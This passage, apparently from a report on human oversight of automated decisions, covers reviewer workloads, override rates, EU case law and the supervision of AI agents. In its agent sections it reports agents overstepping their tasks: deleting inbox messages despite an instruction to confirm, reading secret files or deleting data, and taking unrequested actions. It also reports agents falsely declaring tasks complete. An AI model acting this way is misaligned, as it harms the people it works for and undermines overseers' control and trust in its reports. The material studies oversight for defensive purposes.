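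She could skim every file and study only the doubtful ones, but if skimming takes a minute per file, she has time for only ten full reviews a day (390 × 1 + 10 × 6 = 450 minutes). She could instead review 75 files fully and leave the other 325 unreviewed, which would at least make it clear which decisions a person had considered. An employer that wants a person to consider all 400 needs six reviewers or a tool that makes fewer recommendations.

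The six minutes are an assumption, and an employer should measure the real figure. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives no standard time, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it suggests going through the process several times with the people who do the work. The measurement should include difficult files, because a reviewer who needs two minutes for most applications and twenty for a few will fall behind on the ones that need her attention.

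Reviewers need the right information as well as enough time. In another of the Dutch authority's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues. The employee's calendar shows a dentist's appointment, but a reviewer who sees only the clocking data has no reason to disagree with the algorithm. Reviewers may therefore need permission to look beyond the tool's data, and sometimes to contact the person concerned. The authority warns that such contact can be a burden, so reviewers should know when it is justified.

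More data doesn't always help overseers, because an algorithm may use thousands of data points and nobody can weigh them all. Presentation also matters. A risk score of 0.5 means little to a reviewer who doesn't know what it is based on or how it compares with other people's scores, and a score in red can suggest guilt before she has opened the file.

### Output targets and fear of reprisal

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that targets can undermine oversight even when reviewers have the power to object. Between 2016 and 2019, an automated system compared people's tax records with the income they had reported to the social security agency, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, they had the understanding and, in theory, the power to override the system, but many processed notices without proper review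 because managers set targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

A target can have this effect even if nobody intends it. Suppose a reviewer is expected to complete 75 six-minute reviews in a shift, and each override takes ten extra minutes to document. If she overrides ten recommendations, she loses 100 minutes and completes only about 58 reviews. A colleague who approves everything reaches 75 and looks more productive. The employer could fix this by counting the time overrides take, or by not ranking reviewers on volume.

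Some targets concern the outcome of the review. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens imagines a firm that assesses insurance claims and instructs its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. More time or a clearer screen would not help, because the reviewers are doing what their employer wants. The recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's interviews, who put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, may have done so without being told to. The oversight work should therefore be supervised by someone who isn't responsible for hiring speed or cost.

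Reviewers also need to know that an honest override won't harm their careers. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, the EDPS reports. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that the advisers' handbook told them the system recorded every change. Training also made the oversight worse. One adviser recalled a trainer warning them not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

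The Platform Work Directive forbids reprisals against people who oversee algorithms on platforms, but other employers need their own written policy against reprisals. The policy has to cover overrides that turn out to be wrong, since those are the ones reviewers worry about. An employer can still correct a reviewer who repeatedly rejects good outputs without reading the file, while accepting that careful reviewers will sometimes be mistaken.

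The same restraint is needed when an approval turns out to be wrong. The EDPS recommends a root-cause analysis after failures, which means tracing a failure to the conditions that produced it, such as a workload that allows 68 seconds per file.

### A usable way to stop the system

An overseer who suspects a widespread fault must be able to stop the system before it affects more people. If the tool issues its 400 recommendations evenly over a 7.5-hour day, and a recruiter needs three hours to get permission to pause it, it will issue another 160 in that time. DLA Piper advises companies to settle who can pause a system, and how quickly, in their contracts and governance.

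The employer must also be able to manage without the tool for a while. If recruiters pause it, they must either spend 40 hours reading each day's applications or make the applicants wait. An employer that has planned for neither will press them to switch it back on before anyone has found the fault. It should decide in advance which vacancies can wait and who could help read applications for the rest.

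Stopping a system under pressure can be hard even for skilled professionals. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated flight control sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had received inadequate training and little information about the system, and they hesitated or struggled to override it. Two aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Recruiters have far more time than pilots, but they too need a control that is easy to find and on-screen confirmation that the system has stopped.

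### How courts tell real control from nominal review

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to solely automated decisions, so organisations have a reason to claim human involvement. A court may then have to decide whether their reviewers had real control.

The EU's data protection authorities have issued guidelines on when a claim of human involvement is credible. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider more than the automated result. If a person routinely applies a profile without any real influence on the outcome, the decision still counts as solely automated.

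#### SCHUFA: a score that decides the outcome

The leading judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) concerns credit scores. The German company SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and sells these scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the company about her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores. It withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

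In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides about a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its scoring, and the bank would generally lack the information to explain it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the article's exceptions applied, and the German court had to examine whether national law provided one.

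A recruitment company that scores applicants for employers could be in SCHUFA's position. If its clients reject almost everyone below a certain score, the scoring may count as the decision, even though a recruiter at each client sends the rejection. The judgment doesn't settle every such case, because the court did not examine how bank employees reviewed applications and set no percentage above which a score becomes decisive. If recruiters nearly always agree with the score, their employer would want evidence that they reach their own conclusions.

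People affected by a solely automated decision can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, even when little money is at stake. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a later case before the same court, in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

#### Uber and Ola: reviewers who left no evidence

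On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked at the reviewers themselves when it ruled in three linked cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, Uber had accused drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts, which cost them income.

According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber argued in its defence that software first detected possible fraud and two members of its risk team then took the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's information. This arrangement is fairly strong on paper.

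The court found that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, the team worked in Kraków and nobody had spoken to the drivers. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation. Uber had also not made the reviewers' qualifications clear, according to the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports on harm involving AI.

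The decisions therefore counted as solely automated. Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers, notes that this overturned the lower court's finding on this point. Uber had to give the drivers the data behind the deactivations so they could check whether it was accurate and lawfully used. The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). ADCU, the drivers' union, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that a district court later penalised Uber for disobeying the order in two drivers' cases.

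The other two cases concerned everyday management by algorithm. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the Ola case, drivers wanted information on subjects including a fraud probability score, an earning profile and the allocation of journeys. In the second Uber case, drivers asked how they were matched with passengers, how prices were set and how ratings were calculated. One question was whether such decisions affected drivers significantly enough to fall under Article 22. The court largely granted the requests in all three cases, according to an annotation by Metikoš (2023), a researcher at the University of Amsterdam.

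Uber lost because it did not provide enough evidence of what its reviewers did. An employer that expects to defend its reviewers' role should be able to show who they were, what they looked at besides the system's output, whether they heard from the person affected, and when they changed the result. Much of this evidence will no longer exist if the employer starts collecting it only after a complaint.

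#### A proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The existing exception for decisions necessary for a contract would apply even if a person could have made the decision. People would keep the right to obtain human intervention afterwards. The change would give some companies less reason to have a person review every decision beforehand, but a nominal review would still not count as human involvement. Employers would need to check whether legislators have adopted the proposal before relying on it.

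### The Dutch guidance on meaningful intervention

The Dutch authority turned the legal test into questions an organisation can ask about its own process. It published the final guidance on 23 July 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, 2025). The guidance covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. It calls for manageable workloads, real authority to override decisions, and continued monitoring that includes override rates. The press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome.

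In its consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests asking how many assessments a reviewer makes each day, whether there is a daily minimum, what obstacles reviewers meet when they disagree with the algorithm, and whether disagreeing has negative consequences for them. An employer could put these questions to its recruiters and managers separately. The recruiters may list obstacles that the managers don't report and that a policy document would not reveal.

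The draft also advises organisations to consider when the human enters the process. If a reviewer only checks a finished result, the algorithm may in effect have already decided. The authority doesn't rule out such checks, since a thorough analysis before the final decision can still be meaningful. In October 2024, it also advised that automated systems may select cases for closer inspection without a specific law, provided that somebody has examined the risk of discrimination beforehand and a person then reviews the selected cases meaningfully (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024).

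The guidance is a practical aid, and the authority presents its draft as a set of questions that won't all fit every process. It covers whether human involvement is meaningful, and leaves open when something counts as a "decision" or affects a person "significantly". Following it would probably help an employer defend its process, but a court would still look at what the reviewers actually did.

### The EDPS checklist in daily work

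The EDPS checklist of May 2026 contains more specific arrangements. The table applies six of them to the tool that makes 400 recommendations a day. The 10% sample is an example from the EDPS, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Checklist item | What the employer could do | Cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Workload limit | Assign at most 75 six-minute reviews per shift, and fewer to allow for breaks | Needs six or more reviewers to cover everything |
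| Second reviewer | Have two people independently assess decisions with serious effects, such as a dismissal | Doubles the review time for those cases |
| Authority to halt | Let any overseer pause the whole system without reprisal | Requires a plan for working without the tool |
| Logged overrides | Record the output, the final decision and the reason | Can discourage overrides |
| Sampling | Re-examine 10% of logged decisions, both favourable and unfavourable | 40 files a day, or four hours' work |
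| Tests without AI support | Have reviewers decide some cases with the recommendation hidden | Needs cases with reliable answers |

The EDPS would also keep overseers free of other tasks while they review. This makes the workload limit more realistic, since a recruiter who answers the phone between files doesn't have six minutes for each. It would also rotate people between tasks so that they don't settle into a routine, and give them rest periods after emotionally demanding decisions.

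A second reviewer adds most when she doesn't know what the first one decided. The EDPS distinguishes this parallel arrangement from a sequential one, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision. Sequential review allows more reflection, but a second reviewer who disagrees must then contradict both a machine's recommendation and a colleague's approval. The checklist also calls for a procedure to settle disagreements, including those where a person disagrees with a system's high-confidence output. Without one, the more senior reviewer's view or the system's output will tend to be accepted by default.

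High agreement between reviewers can mislead an employer into thinking they work carefully. If two people each approve 95% of recommendations without reading them, they will still agree about 90% of the time by chance (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905).

Logging overrides creates a conflict, as the Polish job centres showed. An employer has to record overrides to learn from them, but reviewers will disagree less if they know that only their disagreements are recorded. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recognises this chilling effect and advises care in how organisations monitor reviewers and explain the monitoring to them. One remedy is to ask for a short reason for a random selection of approvals and examine those as closely as the overrides, so that approving is no longer the safe choice.

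Testing reviewers without AI support shows how much the tool influences them. Suppose a recruiter agrees with the tool on 97% of files when she sees its recommendation, but on only 85% of similar files when she doesn't. The 12-point gap suggests that the recommendation changes many of her decisions. It does not show whether those decisions get better or worse, because the tool may be correcting her mistakes. Finding that out requires testing her on files with known answers.

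### What an override rate can and cannot show

An override rate is easy to calculate, which makes it tempting as a measure of oversight. DLA Piper points out that a system with almost no overrides may be performing excellently or its reviewers may be relying on it too much, the same doubt that the VioGén audit left open. In the notation used earlier for reviewers' errors, where *e* is the tool's error rate, *h* the share of errors caught and *f* the share of correct outputs rejected:

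override rate = *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*

One number can't reveal three unknowns. The table shows two invented workplaces with the same override rate.

| | Accurate tool, attentive reviewer | Poor tool, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors by the tool | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 80 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors missed | 20 | 920 |

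The two workplaces differ in the outputs their reviewers accepted. Both accepted 9,900, of which about 0.2% were wrong in the first workplace and 9.3% in the second. Examining the overrides would not reveal this difference, because 80 of the 100 were right in each workplace. A random check of 100 accepted outputs would probably find no errors in the first and about nine in the second. At six minutes per file, each check would take ten hours. Whoever does it should judge the files without seeing the tool's recommendation or the reviewer's decision, or they may repeat the same mistakes.

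Overseers also need planted-error tests, which directly measure how many errors a reviewer catches. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also suggests adding randomly chosen people to the cases that an algorithm has selected for review. In fraud detection, for instance, reviewers would know that some of their files had raised no suspicion. If they find fraud as often in the random files as in the flagged ones, either the algorithm is selecting badly or the reviewers are not telling the cases apart.

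Review times can reveal some failures. For example, a reviewer who approves a 12-page file in eight seconds has not read it. A longer review time is less conclusive, because some of the Berlin students opened every gauge they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

Complaints and appeals also help. DLA Piper advises fixing the cause of repeated successful appeals as well as the individual decisions. But a low number of appeals is weak evidence of good decisions, because a rejected applicant who doesn't know what the tool got wrong has little basis for an appeal.

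A high override rate is just as ambiguous. The tool may be poor, the reviewers may distrust it without reason, or a confusing screen may lead them to reject outputs by mistake. If checks confirm that most overrides are right, the reviewers are doing their job well and the tool is performing poorly. The EDPS considers a system's design deficient if it needs frequent intervention to avoid harm, and would keep the system out of use until the risks are addressed.

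The EDPS lists override frequency and the rate at which overseers detect errors among possible performance indicators. Employers should not turn override frequency into a quota. If a manager in the first workplace demanded overrides in 3% of cases, reviewers could comply by rejecting 300 of the 10,000 outputs at random, and on average 297 of those would have been correct.

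## Can employees oversee AI agents that carry out whole tasks?

A CV-ranking tool produces a score, and a person then decides what to do with it. An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools, such as opening files, updating a database or sending email. For example, an accounts employee might tell an agent to process the day's supplier invoices. The agent would read each invoice, look up the purchase order, enter the amount in the ledger, write to the supplier if something is missing, and schedule the payment.

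If the agent takes 12 actions on each of 150 invoices a day, the overseer has to consider 1,800 actions instead of 150 results. The agent may act faster than anyone can read. Some of its actions, such as a payment or an email, are hard or impossible to undo. An early mistake also spreads, because an agent that picks the wrong supplier will then use the wrong order, address and bank account.

Checking an agent's finished work may take more time than the agent was supposed to save, and the work doesn't show everything the agent did. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that an agent can read secret files or delete data while writing a program, and the finished code may contain no trace of it.

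### The argument that agents wear out their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision needs. Their argument has four steps:

1. Somebody has to supervise agents while they work. Developers can't test every sequence of actions beforehand, because agents choose their own, and checking the final output misses some errors.
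2. Current agents ask too much of that person, who has to pursue her own goal, approve actions, follow the plan and foresee side effects while technical detail streams past. People respond by approving requests without paying attention, which is called approval fatigue.
3. People who rely on an agent practise the work less and lose track of what is happening. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.
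4. Careless approvals can then make agents worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, they may end up training agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

The second step has the most direct support. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan as a guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence for the third step comes largely from studies of older automation and chatbots. One of the cited studies found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is weak evidence about whether an accountant who uses AI can still spot a duplicate invoice. The fourth step is a possible feedback loop that nobody has yet measured in a workplace.

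One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They partly agree with a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but no screen design can give a tired employee a break or stop a manager from rewarding speed.

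### How people supervise agents in practice

Most of the data concern software developers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about agents' requests for permission. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

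In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so careful code review did not always extend to the agent's actions. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

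Surveys depend on people's honesty and memory, but companies that sell agents can record what users actually decide. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 97% of permission requests. Like a low override rate, that figure proves little by itself about how carefully they checked. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so people do object when they have a whole proposal to judge.

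Anthropic reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once per session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary request. The testers rejected it in 13.6% of cases. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, though people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

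Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. The article also doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the check blocked. The experiment is still strong evidence against relying on a long series of approval requests, but Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

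People supervise differently as they gain experience. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a February 2026 Anthropic report, new users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% to about 9% of the agent's turns. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more when something seems unusual. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of the report, cautions that part of the shift may come from people changing default settings to suit their preferences.

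This gives the adaptation objection some support, because experienced users seem to switch from approving agents' actions to watching the agents work. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. But the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%). Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. Interruptions may therefore correct the agent's work without preventing much harm.

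### Setting rules in advance

Accounts clerks and other people who don't work in software may behave differently from programmers. Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* They supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions in a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

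One group had to approve each action. A second group decided only the cases that an automated reviewer referred to it, which included all seven unrequested actions. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Rules set in advance |
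|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules did worst because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which only postponed the decision. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, participants approved it two times out of three. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered. People may have been less careful when asked because they felt their rules already protected them, but Yan did not test this.

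The percentages probably understate people's judgement. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The task didn't include this call, but few travellers would mind it. Participants also had none of their own money or files at stake. The gap between the rules and automated review could be due to chance. Still, 35% of those asked to approve each action let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

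### Which actions of an invoice agent need approval?

An employee who approved all 1,800 of the invoice agent's actions, at 15 seconds each, would need 7.5 hours. She would save no time and would probably stop reading the actions long before the end. Approving only consequential actions gives her fewer and more interesting decisions, and it suits what experienced users want. In a survey of 21 experienced users in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

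Limits set in advance work without anyone's attention, but they cover only the problems someone foresaw. Reviewing samples afterwards can reveal a pattern, though usually after the money has been paid. The invoice agent therefore needs a combination of controls. The figures below are illustrative.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders and delivery notes | Nothing to undo | Allow, in the folders the task needs |
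| Enter a draft in the ledger | Yes | Allow and log |
| Ask a supplier for a missing order number | No, but a mistake costs little | Allow, with a fixed text and the address on file |
| Pay a known supplier up to €2,000 when invoice, order and delivery agree | Often not | Allow up to €60,000 a day, and review a sample |
| Make any other payment | Often not | Ask |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Only until the next payment | Never; an employee does it after phoning the supplier |
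| Delete a record | Only if a backup exists | Never |

The daily total matters because 130 payments of €1,900 would each stay under the single-payment limit but add up to €247,000. If the other 20 invoices need approval and each takes five minutes, the employee spends 100 minutes a day on them, enough time to look at the documents.

She also needs the right documents. Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for €4,800 and, a month later, a reminder with a different invoice number. Both match the order and the delivery. The second payment looks correct unless the approval screen shows that the company has already paid for the order in full.

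Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, if an employee rejects a payment because the goods haven't arrived, the agent shouldn't schedule it again for the next morning. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since someone who has approved fifty payments in a row may simply be tired.

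### How Article 14 applies to agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the definition of an AI system covers them. A high-risk agent must therefore meet Article 14 like any other high-risk system.

Paying suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the invoice agent would normally fall outside these rules. That could change if the company also used it to evaluate its clerks' performance, or to judge sole traders' creditworthiness from their personal finances. In its draft classification guidelines, the European Commission treats sole traders as natural persons, but a system meant only to assess companies' creditworthiness is not high-risk.

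A recruiter might tell a general-purpose office agent to read 300 applications, pick 30 and write to everyone else. The agent's provider must design it for oversight, and who counts as the provider depends on how the vendor presents the agent. If the vendor markets it for almost any purpose and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk from the start. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not help a vendor whose advertisements show the agent screening CVs. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules.

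If the vendor has clearly excluded hiring and the employer uses the agent for it anyway, the employer has changed the intended purpose and may become the provider under Article 25. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the same warning to organisations that create their own agent to sift CVs. An employer that became the provider would have to meet Article 14's design requirements itself, along with those on risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment, which few personnel departments could do. Splitting the work between several agents would not avoid the problem, because the Commission would assess them together, as it would a tool's modules.

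Article 14's requirements on reversing outputs and stopping safely are harder to meet when the system acts by itself. Once the agent has emailed 270 rejections, nobody can take them back, so the recruiter can override it only if it pauses before sending. If she stops it after 100 emails, she must be able to find out which applicants received one. A system probably can't satisfy the article unless it pauses before steps that affect applicants and can't be undone, though the article doesn't require approval of every action.

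No official guidance yet confirms that reading. In its answer on agents, the Commission doesn't discuss Article 14 and calls its considerations "only preliminary". It plans further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, and separate ones on when an organisation becomes a provider under Article 25. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, European Partnership for Democracy expected the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026.

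### What training should add

People who supervise agents need practice in writing limits. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", and it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway. Employees should learn the difference between an instruction to an agent, which it may not follow, and a permission that other software enforces. In one exercise, they could turn "pay the small invoices" into a rule that covers the amount, the daily total, the suppliers, the documents that must agree and what happens when they don't. A colleague could then look for an invoice that satisfies the rule but shouldn't be paid, such as the supplier's reminder.

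Trainees could learn to recognise irreversible steps by sorting twenty requested actions into those they could undo alone, those they could undo with help and those they couldn't undo at all. They should then try some of the remedies. A clerk may discover that nobody knows how to restore the ledger from its backup, or that the bank won't cancel a payment after four o'clock.

An agent's report that it has finished a task is weak evidence that it has. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers often found that an agent had declared a task complete when parts were missing or broken. The invoice clerk should compare the agent's summary with the bank statement, the suppliers' statements and the warehouse's delivery records. The ledger can't confirm the summary, because the agent wrote both. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving an agent a task it can't complete, such as summarising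 a deleted file. A trainer could remove one delivery note and see whether the agent reports the gap and, if it doesn't, whether the clerk notices.

These exercises are untested, but they may work better than stories about agents that went wrong. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about the problems doesn't seem to have made these developers more careful.

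Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular practice without the agent, which for a clerk might mean processing ten invoices by hand each month.

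## Should the law rely on human oversight?

Legislators often allow an algorithm to be used only if a person oversees it, but they seldom ask for evidence that people can do this. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. He found that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make faulty or unjust systems look acceptable without improving them.

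Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green thinks all three approaches fail. An organisation may be able to avoid the restriction by adding a nominal reviewer. Officials often use their discretion badly. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. No policy that requires meaningful input defines what that means.

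Green finds the same false reassurance in a 2016 ruling by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin. The court let sentencing judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, provided they also used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence. If it does change sentences, it has to be accurate and fair, and a judge's discretion cannot make it so.

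Green's claim is broader than the evidence supports. Oversight can work better in some jobs than in others. In the knee MRI experiment, clinicians who used the AI tool made fewer mistakes than either the tool or the clinicians made alone. But they could look at the scan themselves, whereas a judge can't see in advance whether a defendant will reoffend. Green is right that legislators rarely find out which jobs oversight works better in.

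The AI Act also avoids one loophole, because adding a human reviewer doesn't take a CV-ranking tool out of the high-risk category. Oversight can still serve as an excuse in public debate. Green describes how Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when the public raised concerns.

### Requiring proof before use

Green does not want governments to drop human oversight and let algorithms decide. He proposes "institutional oversight", which a public agency would have to complete before it uses an algorithm for important decisions:

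1. The agency justifies the algorithm in writing. If people are to oversee it, experiments must first show that they can, and that the algorithm improves their decisions. Researchers would normally test members of the public first and then the officials who would do the job.
2. The public or an elected body reviews the justification and decides whether to approve it. Green's model is a 2018 rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

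Some uses would be rejected immediately because they violate fundamental rights. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision depends on individual circumstances.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides alone or mostly alone | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
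| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Checking that a driving licence is still valid belongs on the left of this table, and choosing whom to interview belongs on the right. Even a good CV-ranking tool would therefore need evidence that it helps recruiters choose better.

The AI Act does not expressly require a test to show that overseers catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains why such proof is difficult. Checklists are simple but may miss ineffective oversight, while experiments take a lot of resources and must cover many different workplaces. Bauer (2026) writes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that an authority can see whether an employer appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person could override the system in practice.

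A reviewer who catches 60% of a tool's errors and rejects 1% of its correct outputs would cut the error rate from 5% to 3%. By a rough calculation, an employer would need about 740 files with known answers to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that improvement. Reviewing them at six minutes each would take 74 hours. A large employer could spare the time, but a firm with one personnel officer could not. The provider could run the trial once for all its customers, but a result from reviewers who had six minutes per file would be weak evidence of how well review works in an office that allows one minute.

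The second stage is harder to apply outside government because a private company has no voters. Approval by workers' representatives would be the nearest equivalent for workplace systems, but the AI Act only requires employers to inform these representatives, and job applicants have none.

### Does the overseer take the blame?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in an automated system can protect the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The nearest operator appears responsible, even if designers and managers had more control over what happened.

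After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers reported "human error". Operators had made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, American headlines focused on the pilots. But ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. This was a known problem, and Airbus had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

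Certification rules can have the same effect. Elish explains that an autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot could be counted as having failed. Article 14 of the AI Act improves on this by making the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that the machine was malfunctioning. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects operators to take the blame mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident.

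Green gives the example of Detroit police arresting the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but they had not chosen the system.

#### Who has to pay compensation?

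Elish studied public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and left legal liability aside. EU law is less likely to let a provider shift the cost of an injury to the overseer. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products even if the manufacturers were not at fault. It covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. According to a recital, courts should treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

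If a defective X-ray tool hides a collapsed lung and a tired radiologist also misses it, the provider cannot pay the patient less under Article 13 because of the radiologist's mistake, though national law may let it recover some of the money from others. The provider also cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract. An instruction to check every image would not be enough to protect it either. According to a recital, warnings do not make a defective product safe, and manufacturers must allow for foreseeable lapses of concentration.

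The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But courts must presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety rules that protect against the kind of harm the patient suffered. The provider can rebut that presumption. Once Article 14 applies to medical devices, a confusing review screen that breaches it could strengthen a patient's claim.

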